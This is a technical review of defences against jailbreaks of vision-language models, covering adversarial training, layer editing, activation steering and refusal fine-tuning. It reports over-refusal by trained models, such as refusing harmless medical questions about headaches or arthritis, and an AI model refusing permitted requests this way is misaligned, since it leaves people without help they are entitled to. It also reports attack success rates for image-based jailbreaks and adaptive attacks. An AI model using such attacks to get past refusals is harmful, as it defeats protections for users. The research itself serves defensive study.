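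| Model | Attack success: original | Robust encoder | ProEAT | LLaVA-Bench: original | Robust encoder | ProEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.2% | 43.8% | 5.4% | 54.5% | 50.8% | 57.7% |
| Bunny-4B | 26.6% | 26.6% | 0.2% | 55.4% | 50.1% | 54.7% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 (8.2B) | 43.4% | 32.0% | 6.8% | 65.0% | 58.4% | 61.5% |

Bunny lost about 3 to 4 points on LLaVA-Bench in becoming almost fully resistant to FigStep attacks. The two ProEAT figures make the loss look close to zero because they come from different points in training. After one pass through the data, the model scored 54.7%, but the attacks still succeeded 17% of the time. Attack success reached 0.2% only after the second pass, when the score was 52.7%, and a third pass lowered the score to 51.3%.

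The wording of the refusals also affected the results. Training on one stock refusal stopped every FigStep attack, but LLaVA's score fell to 50.5% because the model began to use that refusal on legitimate questions. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, the score was 57.7% and FigStep succeeded 18% of the time. The 18% figure is unstable, since FigStep succeeded 7% and 4% of the time in two other comparisons that report the same 57.7% score.

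An experiment on Bunny supports the emphasis on images. After a single pass of adversarial training that searched over text alone, attacks succeeded 27% of the time on average, about the same as with no defence. When the search was over images alone, the average was 7%. On LLaVA, by contrast, CAT stopped most disruptive images using text alone. The two projects used different models, searches and tests, so neither result establishes how much of the search has to be visual.

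### Robust image encoders

Hardening only the image encoder is attractive because a developer can do it once and use the result in several models. LLaVA-1.5's CLIP encoder has roughly 300 million parameters, so each step of the search for adversarial images takes far less compute than a pass through a 7-billion-parameter backbone.

FARE, the method in *Robust CLIP*, trains a new encoder to give altered images the same vectors that the original encoder gives the unaltered ones. It needs images but no labels or harmful material. Training takes two passes through ImageNet, a set of about 1.3 million photographs. Because the new vectors stay close to the old ones, a developer can swap the new encoder into LLaVA without retraining the projector or backbone.

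*Robust CLIP* measures this closeness as the average squared distance from the original encoder's vectors. A small attack on the image moved the original CLIP's vectors by 903.8. Under the same attack, the vectors from a FARE encoder trained against changes of up to 2/255 were 103.9 away from the original, and those from one trained against changes of up to 4/255 were 81.9 away. FARE training also moved the vectors of clean images, which ideally would not move at all, by 32.7 for the first encoder and 47.6 for the second. TeCoA, an earlier method that trains with image labels, moved them by 236.9 and 292.7. These distances do not translate directly into lost accuracy, but in LLaVA-13B the FARE encoders also stayed closer than TeCoA's to the original model's performance. *Robust CLIP* ran that test only on clean images because measuring robustness takes so much computing.

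In the ProEAT comparison, encoder training lowered LLaVA-Bench scores by 3.7 to 6.6 points and gave almost no protection from jailbreaks on two of the three models. The weak protection counts less against encoder training than it may seem to, because robust encoders address hidden manipulation of images, and most of JailBreakV-28K consists of readable requests in text. An encoder that gives stable vectors for a slightly altered photograph should still represent a picture of a harmful question accurately, and the backbone then has to refuse it.

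Two other projects, Robust-LLaVA and Double Visual Defense, use adversarial training at a much larger scale. Robust-LLaVA takes encoders already trained adversarially on large image collections and trains the rest of the model to use them. Double Visual Defense trains its encoder adversarially on web-scale pairs of images and text, then continues with adversarial examples during visual instruction tuning. Both make robustness part of building the model, which takes an amount of training closer to pre-training than to SafeMLLM's four hours.

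### Attacks the search does not cover

SafeMLLM's results on FigStep and MM-SafetyBench are good evidence that robustness can carry over to new attacks. Its training included no pictures of text, yet those attacks almost never succeeded afterwards on any of the six models. ProEAT's results are more mixed. On LLaVA, it reduced FigStep's success rate from 36% to 18%, while VLGuard reduced it to zero. But text templates designed to get round refusals succeeded 8% of the time against ProEAT and 50% against VLGuard. Supporters of a small curated dataset can fairly reply that ordinary fine-tuning already handles the attacks most users could mount.

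Generalising to a new way of hiding a harmful request is also easier than recognising a request whose harm is never stated. Both methods start from an explicitly harmful question and change what surrounds it. *CrossGuard* (Zhang, Li and Lu) describes a different problem, in which harmless-looking text and a harmless-looking image express a dangerous intention only together. Searching around an explicit question will not produce such a pair, so *CrossGuard* widens the search, using reinforcement learning to generate these combinations across 14 subject areas. This keeps the principle of adversarial training, but the developer now needs a generator and a way to judge its output, which is more work than following a gradient for 40 steps.

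SafeMLLM's two tests of usefulness also don't measure over-refusal. They consist of ordinary questions about images, so a model could pass both while refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. LLaVA did much the same after training on VLGuard without ordinary examples.

Critics can also question the attacker that SafeMLLM assumes. Someone who holds a model's weights doesn't need a disruptive image, because they can easily fine-tune the refusals away. Adversarial training is not meant to prevent that. It makes more sense when the attacker and the model's operator are different people. For example, an attacker could compute an image using a published model and send it to a company that runs the same model. If a developer keeps the weights private, white-box results describe a worst case that most attackers cannot reach directly, although an attack computed on one model sometimes works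 on another.

Another approach is to make adversarial images harder to find. *Q-MLLM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds vector quantisation to the model, which replaces each image vector with the nearest entry from a fixed list. Small changes to the pixels often leave the chosen entry the same, and the jump between entries leaves an attacker no smooth gradient to follow. This could avoid the search for attacks that adversarial training repeats at every update, but it changes the model's architecture, so it suits new models better than finished ones. Attackers can also replace the jump with a smooth approximation when they compute their attack, so tests of this defence have to include such attacks.

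## The case for editing layers or activations instead of retraining

Safety fine-tuning, preference training and adversarial training all change a model by running examples through it many times. Supporters of editing and steering think most of that work is unnecessary. They argue that the backbone already separates harmful requests from harmless ones and that an image only disturbs the internal signals that would have led to a refusal, so a small correction in the right place should be enough. Layer editing makes this correction once by rewriting a few weight matrices, while activation steering adjusts the signals on every request as the model runs.

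### Why a harmless picture can stop a refusal

*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, by Liu, Shang and colleagues, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on VLSafe, a set of 1,110 malicious requests that need no image to be understood, each paired with a harmless picture. The model gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests when it received only the text, 61.5% when it also received the picture, and 56.9% when it received a blank image instead. The text and the weights were the same each time, so visual training cannot have erased these refusals. On a set of jailbreak prompts collected online, the rate rose less, from 12.7% without an image to 21.5% with one.

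Zong and colleagues found that LLaVA also complied with harmful text-only requests more often than the language model it was built on, so masking explains only part of the loss of safety. A correction that only undoes the effect of the image would not restore the safety lost on text-only requests.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, looked for the cause in the model's activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer. They trained a linear probe to tell safe from unsafe instructions using only the activations at one layer. When captions replaced the images, the probe was right about 90% of the time in the middle layers, compared with about 65% with the images themselves. They then applied a probe trained on captions to inputs with images. It labelled about 95% of the safe instructions and about 70% of the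 unsafe ones as safe.

The error was also larger when attacks succeeded. Zou and colleagues measured how closely the shift caused by an image matched the direction from "unsafe" to "safe", where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity was above 0.7 for requests that got past the model's refusals and below 0.2 for those that did not.

One of these results does not fit well with the premise that the image only displaces the signals. If that were so, a probe trained on images should have learned the new boundary and done well, but it scored 65%, which suggests that some of the information was missing. However, each probe had only 128 instructions of each kind to learn from, and Mitra and colleagues did far better with the attention heads of a newer model. Whether information is missing probably depends on the model and on which signals one reads.

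### How EVA rewrites a layer

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *EVA*, describe what they call the first use of model editing as a safety defence for vision-language models. It changes the feed-forward part of a few layers in the backbone. This part comes after the attention heads and transforms each token's vector $x$ separately:

$$k = \sigma(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x), \qquad v = W_{\text{down}}\, k$$

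Here $\sigma$ is the layer's activation function and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. Wang and colleagues treat this as a memory, in which the key $k$ represents what the layer has detected and the value $v$ is what the layer adds in response. The last step is a matrix multiplication, so a developer can attach a new value to a given key by solving a linear equation for $W_{\text{down}}$ instead of training it.

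To find the harmful keys, the developer first has GPT-4o pick out the word that makes a request harmful, such as "hack". The developer then generates several harmful sentences containing that word, runs them through the model and averages the word's key across them, so that the result does not depend on one phrasing. For the image, the method uses the model's attention weights to find the image token that the harmful word attends to most strongly on average, then averages that token's key in the same way.

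Each key then needs a value that leads to a refusal. With the weights frozen, the developer searches for the vector $v^*$ that works best in place of the layer's output:

$$v^* = \arg\min_v \Big[ -\log p_v(y_{\text{safe}} \mid I, q) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_u\, \text{KL}\big(p_v(\cdot \mid u) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid u)\big) \Big]$$

The first term makes the refusal $y_{\text{safe}}$ likely for the image $I$ and request $q$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, uses KL divergence to penalise changes from the original model's predictions on harmless requests $u$.

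The final step writes the new pairs into the matrix. If $K_E$ holds the harmful keys as columns and $V_E$ their refusal values, the edited matrix is

$$\hat{W} = W + R\,K_E^T\,(C + K_E K_E^T)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_E - W K_E$$

where $W$ is the old $W_{\text{down}}$ and $R$ is the gap between the values wanted and the values the layer now gives. The matrix $C$ summarises which keys are active in ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia. It makes the update avoid directions that the model uses often.

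A toy layer with two features and a single output shows the effect. Suppose a positive output leads towards answering and a negative one towards refusing. Let $W = (2, 1)$, and let the harmful key activate both features, so $k = (1, 1)^T$ and the output is 3. The target is −2, so $R = -5$. The first feature is rare in ordinary text and the second is common, so $C$ has 0.125 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then

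$$k^T(C + kk^T)^{-1} = (0.8,\ 0.1), \qquad \hat{W} = (2, 1) - 5\,(0.8,\ 0.1) = (-2,\ 0.5)$$

The harmful key now gives −1.5, which is 90% of the way to the target. The output for an ordinary input that activates only the common feature changes little, from 1 to 0.5. But the output for a harmless input that activates only the rare feature flips from 2 to −2. The matrix $C$ protects what is common, so it may not protect a harmless question about an unusual, dangerous-sounding subject.

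Wang and colleagues spread the correction over several neighbouring layers. The highest layer receives the full correction, the layer below it half, the next a third, and so on. The method leaves the harmful knowledge in the model, whereas unlearning is meant to suppress it.

### The edit's cost and results

EVA used 200 editing examples, while VLGuard has 2,977. Wang and colleagues built EVA's examples from requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, and paired each request with a generated picture and a picture of the harmful word. On one A40 processor, editing InternVL3.5-8B, a recent open model, took 0.8 hours, while training it on VLGuard took 2.0 hours. Both used far less processor time than LLaVA-1.5's original training, which ran on faster A100s.

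EVA also needs less memory than full fine-tuning. A standard optimiser keeps two extra numbers for each weight it trains, or 14 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model, while EVA trains only the value vectors. It must also store $C$. In a backbone the size of LLaVA-1.5-7B's, each key has 11,008 entries, so $C$ has about 121 million entries per edited layer and takes up roughly half a gigabyte.

The attacks in the next table come from MM-SafetyBench and combine a generated scene with a picture of text. MM-Vet v2 is a newer version of MM-Vet, and MMStar is another benchmark of general visual ability.

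| Model | Version | Attack success | MM-Vet v2 | MMMU | MMStar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | 37% | 28.5 | 31.3 | 32.5 |
| | VLGuard | 14% | 28.1 | 32.1 | 32.3 |
| | EVA | 13% | 28.3 | 33.4 | 32.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original | 51% | 56.9 | 49.9 | 60.1 |
| | VLGuard | 11% | 46.6 | 50.2 | 61.6 |
| | EVA | 0% | 55.5 | 48.2 | 60.9 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Original | 48% | 69.1 | 57.6 | 68.3 |
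| | VLGuard | 11% | 67.5 | 57.1 | 67.0 |
| | EVA | 3% | 69.3 | 57.6 | 67.5 |

EVA is clearly safer than VLGuard on the two newer models, but the two methods are nearly equal on LLaVA, where the average attack success rate across all 18 safety tests is 1.7% for EVA and 2.1% for VLGuard. Apart from VLGuard's ten-point drop on one test of Qwen2.5-VL, the differences in general performance are small and favor neither method consistently. None of the three general-performance benchmarks measures over-refusal, which is the failure one would most expect from an edit tied to words like "hack".

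Choosing the layer was fairly easy. Wang and colleagues tried layers 4 to 28 of Qwen2.5-VL and 4 to 36 of InternVL3.5. Layers 8 and 9 gave the best balance of safety and ability, and earlier research on editing had identified the same layers in the text-only backbones. Developers can probably reuse known settings for a familiar backbone.

Choosing the image token requires much more care. When Wang and colleagues edited a random image token in Qwen2.5-VL, attack success fell to zero, but the model lost most of its usefulness, with its MM-Vet v2 score dropping from 56.9 to 10.4. Editing more tokens also reduced usefulness. On InternVL3.5, editing the single most relevant token left the score at 69.3, editing two lowered it to 45.4, and editing three lowered it to 19.7. An edit can therefore be local, changing only a few matrices, and still ruin the whole model.

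The editing examples also have to include the kinds of attack the developer wants to stop. When the images contained only pictures of text, attacks that combined a scene with text still succeeded 39% of the time on InternVL3.5. When the images contained only generated scenes, attacks using pictures of text succeeded 36% of the time. Edits carried over better between categories of harm, and editing LLaVA with examples from a single category also reduced successful attacks in other categories.

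EVA edits the model to refuse every harmful request with the same stock apology. When Wang and colleagues instead edited in a specific, explained refusal for each request, average attack success on InternVL3.5 was 16.3%, compared with 4.0% for the stock apology. They suggest that an edit to so few weights cannot hold many different answers. Builders of preference datasets rate explained refusals above bare ones, so they would count this limitation as a loss.

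Attackers who adapt to the edited model can regain some success. Disruptive images computed on the original LLaVA never worked on the edited model, but images computed on the edited model itself succeeded 12.5% of the time on average, compared with 63.5% for the original. Supporters of adversarial training could object that EVA never searches for such images, though supporters of editing could reply that it held up rather well anyway.

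### DELMAN and LED, the text-only forerunners

EVA was developed from DELMAN, the same group's earlier method for text-only models. Wang and colleagues also tested EVA without the visual keys, which is close to the DELMAN approach. On Vicuna-7B, this took 0.4 hours and cut average attack success from 82.1% to 6.8%. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of 10, fell by up to 0.58 points for four of the five language models.

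The text-only edit only partly protected vision-language models. Attacks combining a scene with text succeeded 33% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 22% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 13% and 0% when the edit included visual keys. Zong and colleagues had found a similar limit in fine-tuning, where text-only safety data did little to stop attacks that used pictures of text.

Layer-specific editing (LED) starts by finding the layers that produce refusals. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) cut out runs of consecutive layers for each of 100 harmful prompts until the model complied, then counted which layers they had removed most often. These "safety layers" were nearly all early ones.

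LED then looks for layers that push towards the harmful answer. Each layer's output can be turned into a guess at the next word, which the model normally does only at the end. If a layer gives "Sorry" a score of 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, and the jailbroken model then writes "Sure", that layer's toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Layers that average above 0.5 become targets, and most of them are near the end of the model. LED trains the early layers until the target layers also point to a refusal. This is fine-tuning restricted to a few layers, whereas EVA solves an equation directly. LED used 200 harmful prompts, plus another 500 adversarial ones to find the target layers.

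Five kinds of jailbreak succeeded against Mistral-7B between 85% and 100% of the time before LED, and 11.3% of the time on average after it. LoRA training on the same data left the rates between 34% and 71%, so choosing which layers to edit accounted for part of LED's improvement.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the obvious choice of layers was not the best:

| Layers edited in Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | Attack success, four jailbreaks |
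|---|---|---|
| None | 7.26 | 85% to 100% |
| 2 to 9 (early only) | 6.64 | 5.0% to 13.4% |
| 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 (early and middle) | 7.08 | 8.1% to 13.4% |
| 2 to 6 and 26 to 28 (early and late) | 6.78 | 13.4% to 32.7% |

Editing only early layers gave the lowest attack success but reduced helpfulness the most, because the model became too sensitive to harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. Moving three of the eight edits to the middle of the model restored most of the lost helpfulness. VLGuard's ordinary examples address the same trade-off through data, while here the developer manages it by choosing which layers to edit.

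### Steering the signals while the model runs

Steering leaves the weights alone. The method of Liu and colleagues, called CMRM, tries to subtract whatever an image does to the activations merely by being an image. For a request with activations $h_o$, it computes

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c)$$

where $h_t$ comes from the text alone and $h_c$ from the same text with a meaningless image. The difference between them should capture the effect of having any picture at all, without the content of this one. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

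The method has a sample-level version, which computes the difference separately for each request, and a dataset-level version, which takes the main direction of the differences across a set of examples and applies it to every request. On VLSafe, the sample-level version cut LLaVA-7B's share of unsafe answers from 61.53% to 3.15%, and the dataset-level version cut it to 5.41%. Accuracy on ScienceQA fell from 68.0% to 66.1% with the sample-level version and 65.9% with the dataset-level version.

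Zou and colleagues object that the effect of an image is not all bad, since some of it carries what the picture shows. Their method, ShiftDC, removes only the part of the shift that points towards "safe". The model first writes a caption for the image. ShiftDC then compares the activations with the image, $x_{vl}$, and with the caption in its place, $x_{tt}$:

$$\hat{x} = x_{vl} - \frac{(x_{vl} - x_{tt}) \cdot s}{\|s\|^2}\, s$$

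The vector $s$ points from unsafe to safe. Zou and colleagues estimated it in advance from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions.

Suppose activations have two components, safety and visual detail, so $s = (1, 0)$. The caption version gives $(-2, 1)$, which is on the unsafe side, and the image version gives $(1, 4)$, which looks safe. The shift is $(3, 3)$, and its part along $s$ is $(3, 0)$. Subtracting that part from the image activation gives $(-2, 4)$, which keeps the image's visual detail but has the caption's safety value. In effect, ShiftDC uses the caption to determine whether the input is dangerous, so it can't correct for a dangerous detail that the caption leaves out.

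For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut FigStep's success rate from 62.4% to 8.5%, while the MM-Vet score barely changed, from 30.5 to 30.4. On MM-SafetyBench's combined images, the average success rate fell only from 70.5% to 43.6%. The rate for attacks seeking help with illegal activity fell from 78.3% to 7.2%, but the rates for requests for legal opinions (99.0% to 98.0%) and financial advice (97.5% to 99.0%) hardly changed. The backbone answered nearly all of these legal and financial requests without an image too, so there was no refusal to restore. Many people would not call such answers harmful, but a developer who wanted a model to decline these requests would have to teach it to do so.

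The scoring makes the method look somewhat more effective than it is. Zou and colleagues used string matching to check responses against a list of refusal phrases that includes "However" and "avoid", which can easily appear in a harmful answer.

*SafeSteer*, a method for vision-language models that shares its name with the text-only training method described earlier, gets its steering direction from the difference between the model's activations with and without a short safety prefix before the request. That difference is noisy, so the developer collects many of them in advance and uses singular value decomposition to find their main directions. At run time, the method strengthens the part of each new request's difference that lies along those directions and weakens the rest.

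A small classifier decides how hard to steer. If it puts the probability that a request is malicious at $p$, the strength is

$$\alpha = \alpha_{\text{init}}\,(2p - 1)$$

With $p = 0.9$, the model is steered towards safety at 80% of the maximum strength. With $p = 0.2$, it is steered in the opposite direction at 60% of the maximum, which is meant to make answers to harmless requests more informative. If the classifier mistakes a malicious request for a harmless one, the model would therefore be steered towards answering it.

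The tests used 40 requests about illegal activity, each in eight forms. On LLaVA-1.5 the average success rate fell from 62.8% to 5.9%. The result is encouraging but covers only one narrow kind of harm.

Some methods check the model's answer at test time instead of steering it. ETA ("evaluating then aligning") judges each answer and revises it if necessary. In *SafeSteer*'s tests, ETA let through 20.0% of attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and 5.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, compared with 3.7% for SafeSteer on Qwen2.5-VL. ETA stopped every example of one optimised attack on LLaVA, but 47.5% of FigStep attacks, which use pictures of text, still succeeded. Like a guard model, this kind of check makes the user wait longer for an answer.

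Others add a warning to the prompt. AdaShield, for example, adds an instruction to examine the image and the request carefully before replying. Zou and colleagues found that such a prompt pushed the activations of both harmless and harmful inputs towards the unsafe side, which explains why it can cause a lot of over-refusal. ShiftDC's correction stops at the caption's position, so it should shift harmless requests less. Zou and colleagues report that the share of harmless questions the models classified as unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points, though the questions came from ordinary benchmarks and were not chosen to sound dangerous.

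### What "training-free" leaves out

Authors of steering methods often call them training-free. The term is accurate for the backbone's weights, but it covers several other expenses:

| Method | Before release | On every request |
|---|---|---|
| EVA | 200 harmful examples, a strong model to find harmful words, 0.8 hours of editing | Nothing |
| CMRM, dataset-level | A set of example requests, run with and without a meaningless image | A stored correction |
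| CMRM, sample-level | Choice of strength and layers | Two extra passes, one without the image and one with a meaningless one |
| ShiftDC | 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions | A caption, then another pass |
| SafeSteer | Harmful and harmless examples, a trained classifier | A second reading of the request with the prefix |

Calibration examples are a form of safety data. They need no written answers, which removes much of the labelling, but someone still has to collect harmful requests and mark them as harmful. *SafeSteer* presents its method as training-free, although its classifier learns from labelled requests. EVA does not claim to be training-free, and its editing examples depend on a capable labeller. The edited Llama-2 model scored 6.31 on MT-Bench when GPT-4o picked out the harmful words, but 5.39 when Llama-2-7B did.

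The time added to each request can quickly add up to more than the training time. ShiftDC raised the average response time on MM-SafetyBench from 0.34 to 0.60 seconds. At an extra 0.26 seconds each, about 28,000 requests add up to two hours, which is how long VLGuard training took in Wang and colleagues' comparison. The request count is rough because the two measurements may not come from the same hardware, but a public service would pass it very soon. The delay also matters more for short answers than for long ones, because the caption ShiftDC needs takes about as long to write either way.

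The effort of tuning is harder to measure. Liu and colleagues got the best results from CMRM on LLaVA-7B by correcting all 32 layers, which left 4.3% of answers unsafe, compared with 16.9% when they corrected only layers 5 to 24. But Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC, on a model of the same family, worked worst when they corrected every layer and best when they started from the middle. Setting CMRM's correction strength $\alpha$ above 1 often made the models less useful. SafeSteer has at least seven settings, including the layer to steer, the number of tokens to steer and the size of the safety subspace. A developer would have to check choices like these for each new model, and rerun safety tests and general benchmarks for every check.

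All of these methods need access to the model's internals, which customers who use it through a company's interface do not have. If a developer publishes the weights, EVA's correction is included because it is part of them. Steering is applied by the software that runs the model, so people who download the weights do not get it, and a careless operator can leave it out.

### Competitors' tests of each other's methods

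The comparisons between these methods come from papers that propose a competing method, and the results depend heavily on who ran the test. In LED's own paper, it lowered Llama-2-7B's MT-Bench score by 0.07 points and Mistral-7B's by 0.18. When Wang and colleagues ran LED as a baseline, the drops were 1.09 for Llama-2-7B and 0.84 for Mistral-7B, and Vicuna-7B's score fell from 6.77 to 3.70. LED also took 6.2 hours in their tests, compared with 0.4 for their own text-only edit. A default setting that suits one model may suit another badly, and researchers have little reason to tune a method that competes with their own.

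Ordinary fine-tuning with VLGuard beat CMRM in one of these comparisons, though Liu and colleagues included VLGuard only for reference and warned that comparing a trained model with an untrained one is unfair. On LLaVA-7B, 0.23% of answers on VLSafe were unsafe with the post-hoc version of VLGuard, compared with 3.15% at best with CMRM. VLGuard also scored 88.1 on a test of visual conversation, compared with 79.2 for the original model and 77.3 to 78.7 for CMRM. On the 13B model, the unsafe rates were much closer, at 0.56% for VLGuard and 0.79% for CMRM.

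Editing looks like the better low-resource alternative to retraining, because it adds nothing to each request and matched or beat VLGuard on the three models that Wang and colleagues tried. That result comes from one research group testing its own method. VLGuard's training run took only 1.2 hours longer, so developers would benefit most from needing fewer examples.

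## Does the training data have to be harmful, visual and labelled?

EVA needed only 200 examples, but each was still a harmful request paired with an image made for it. Almost every dataset so far has included harmful requests, images, and labels or correct answers from a person or a strong model. All three make the data harder to produce, because harmful material is unpleasant to collect and check, images have to match the requests, and labels take time or paid queries. Several research groups have tried leaving out one of the three.

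### Refusing harmless questions

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, began by taking VLGuard apart. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on several altered versions of the dataset, adding 5,000 ordinary examples in every case but the last:

| Change to VLGuard | MM-SafetyBench requests answered | Harmful text refused (XSTest) | Harmless text answered (XSTest) |
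|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18% | 96.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmless requests removed | 0.18% | 96.0% | 76.8% |
| Images swapped for unrelated harmless ones | 0.18% | 93.0% | 79.2% |
| Explained refusals replaced by one stock sentence | 0.12% | 99.0% | 70.8% |
| Ordinary examples left out | 0.05% | 99.0% | 52.0% |

GPT-4V's careful explanations and the matching images added almost nothing to the model's resistance to attack. Only leaving out the ordinary examples had a large effect, making the model refuse nearly half of the harmless questions. Three other models behaved much the same way, except that on a version of LLaVA-NeXT built on Llama 3, 38.4% of FigStep attacks succeeded after training with unrelated images, compared with none after training with VLGuard's own images.

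If the images and explanations hardly matter, the harmful requests may not either. To test this, Wang and colleagues took 2,000 questions from LLaVA-Med, a dataset of conversations about medical images, and replaced each answer with the same one-sentence refusal. They mixed these with 5,000 ordinary LLaVA examples. Refusals made up 28.6% of the resulting training set, and none of the examples were chosen for being dangerous.

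| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Original | VLGuard | Refusals of harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench requests answered | 96.37% | 0.18% | 5.60% |
| FigStep requests answered | 100% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Harmful text refused (XSTest) | 75.5% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Harmless text answered (XSTest) | 92.0% | 77.2% | 90.4% |
| Ordinary image requests answered (MMInstruct) | 100% | 99.0% | 88.4% |

On three other models, attacks from MM-SafetyBench succeeded less than 4% of the time after this training, and FigStep attacks succeeded at most 3.2% of the time.

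Training on this dataset made the model only slightly better at refusing harmful text, whereas training on VLGuard removed most of that weakness. It also made the model refuse more than a tenth of the ordinary requests in MMInstruct, an instruction dataset not used in the training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned to refuse requests to describe an image because LLaVA-Med contains many of them. When the refused questions came from LLaVA's own training data instead, accuracy on ScienceQA fell by around 15% and attacks succeeded more often than with the medical set. A developer would therefore want to take the refused questions from a subject that its product doesn't cover, which rules out LLaVA-Med for a medical assistant.

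The scoring also partly explains the low attack rates. Wang and colleagues used string matching and counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, including answers about health and personal finance. Their examples of successful defence include a refusal to discuss a persistent headache with fever and a refusal to list signs of arthritis. Many people would call those refusals mistakes, and a model trained to refuse medical questions is especially likely to make them.

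The method also needs a high concentration of refusals. Wang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's full visual instruction tuning with added refusals equal to 2% or 5% of the original data. Attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell only to about 60%, and FigStep still succeeded more than 99% of the time. The 2% run contained about 13,000 refusals. In Zong and colleagues' mixed fine-tuning, VLGuard made up 0.3% of the data, with about 2,000 refusals, yet FigStep never succeeded. The two groups' tests were not identical, but the gap is too wide to be explained by that difference. When refusals are rare in the training data, it helps a great deal if the refused requests are harmful. A model can then learn what distinguishes those requests from the rest, whereas refusals scattered over ordinary medical questions have no useful pattern to learn.

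### Forgotten or masked

Wang and colleagues think that visual training, which nearly always rewards an answer, makes a model tend to comply, and that this tendency masks its earlier safety training without erasing it. In their view, the model can still detect harmful requests, and training it on a batch of refusals, whatever their subject, leads it to refuse such requests again.

Their main argument is that the model must already have been able to distinguish attacks from ordinary visual questions, since the training data did not teach the difference. After training on data with 28.6% refusals, the model refused nearly all the attacks and kept its accuracy on ScienceQA and VizWiz almost unchanged. If it could not recognise harm in requests with images, it should have refused both kinds of request at about the rate in the training data. Attacks would then have succeeded about 70% of the time,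 and accuracy on ordinary visual questions would have dropped by 15 to 20 points.

The wording of the new refusals also supports this account. During training, Wang and colleagues scored only the stock sentence and left out the full stop and the end marker, so the model did not learn to stop there. When LLaVA refused a request about chemical weapons, it added that developing them is illegal and immoral, although no training example had contained a reason. It also gave a reason for refusing to help the patient with a headache. Yi-VL-6B, another of the four models, usually gave vague reasons.

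The argument about where refusals appear has a gap, because the two kinds of test differed in format as well as harm. FigStep's pictures of numbered lists and requests for detailed steps look nothing like ScienceQA's short factual questions. A model could refuse FigStep's prompts because their format is unusual, and still answer ScienceQA's questions. Testing harmless requests in FigStep's format would separate the two explanations. The refusal to list signs of arthritis, a request in that format, suggests that format may play some part.

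Liu and colleagues' test with a blank image also supports masking, but only for requests that include an image. The test cannot explain why LLaVA refuses harmful text without an image less often than its backbone, Vicuna, does. Training on refused medical questions raised LLaVA's refusal rate on such text only to 82%, closing about half the gap to Vicuna's rate of about 90%.

VLGuard raised refusals of harmful text to 96.5%, even though all its examples come with images. The medical refusals also all came with images, so the images don't explain why they did less to correct the habit of complying with harmful text. The difference is that VLGuard's requests are harmful. The other models show the same contrast. Yi-VL-6B, for example, refused 67.0% of harmful text after the medical refusals and 93.0% after VLGuard.

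Both sides are probably right, but about different requests. LLaVA seems to keep most of its ability to recognise plainly harmful requests that come with an image, and it needs only a little training to refuse them. Some of its refusals of harmful text have weakened, however, and training on harmful examples restores these much better than training without them. Training without harmful examples also depends on what the backbone learned earlier, so there is little reason to expect it to work on a model that never had safety training.

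### Safety from text alone

Harmful text is much cheaper than harmful images, and large public collections of it already exist. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024) argues that training on text should be enough. Every input to a vision-language model passes through the language backbone before the model answers, so training the backbone not to give harmful answers should work whether the request arrives as text or as an image.

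They used unlearning, which pushes a model away from harmful answers. For a harmful request $x_h$, a harmful answer $y_h$, a refusal $y_r$ and an ordinary request $x_n$, training minimises

$$-\eta_h\, \ell(x_h, y_h) + \eta_r\, \ell(x_h, y_r) + \eta_u\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_n) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the usual supervised loss. The minus sign on the first term reverses ordinary training and makes the harmful answer less likely. The second term teaches a refusal, and the third keeps answers to ordinary requests close to those of the original model. The weights $\eta_h$, $\eta_r$ and $\eta_u$ were 0.5, 1 and 1.

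Chakraborty and colleagues trained only the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-7B, using harmful questions and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and ordinary questions from TruthfulQA, both text-only. They compared the result with training on image attacks. Jailbreak in Pieces hides the harmful part of a request in an altered image beside harmless text, and miniJailBreakV is a sample of many text and image attacks. Llama Guard judged the answers:

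| Training | Jailbreak in Pieces | miniJailBreakV | Hours on one L4 processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.7% | 37.5% | |
| Unlearning on text | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Unlearning on FigStep images | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 |
| Supervised refusals, FigStep images | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 |
| Supervised refusals, JailBreakV images | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 |

Text unlearning did best on both tests and took about a sixth of the time. Accuracy on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about images, stayed at about 68%. However, a reward model trained on human preferences scored the answers to held-out TruthfulQA questions at 0.31, down from 0.49.

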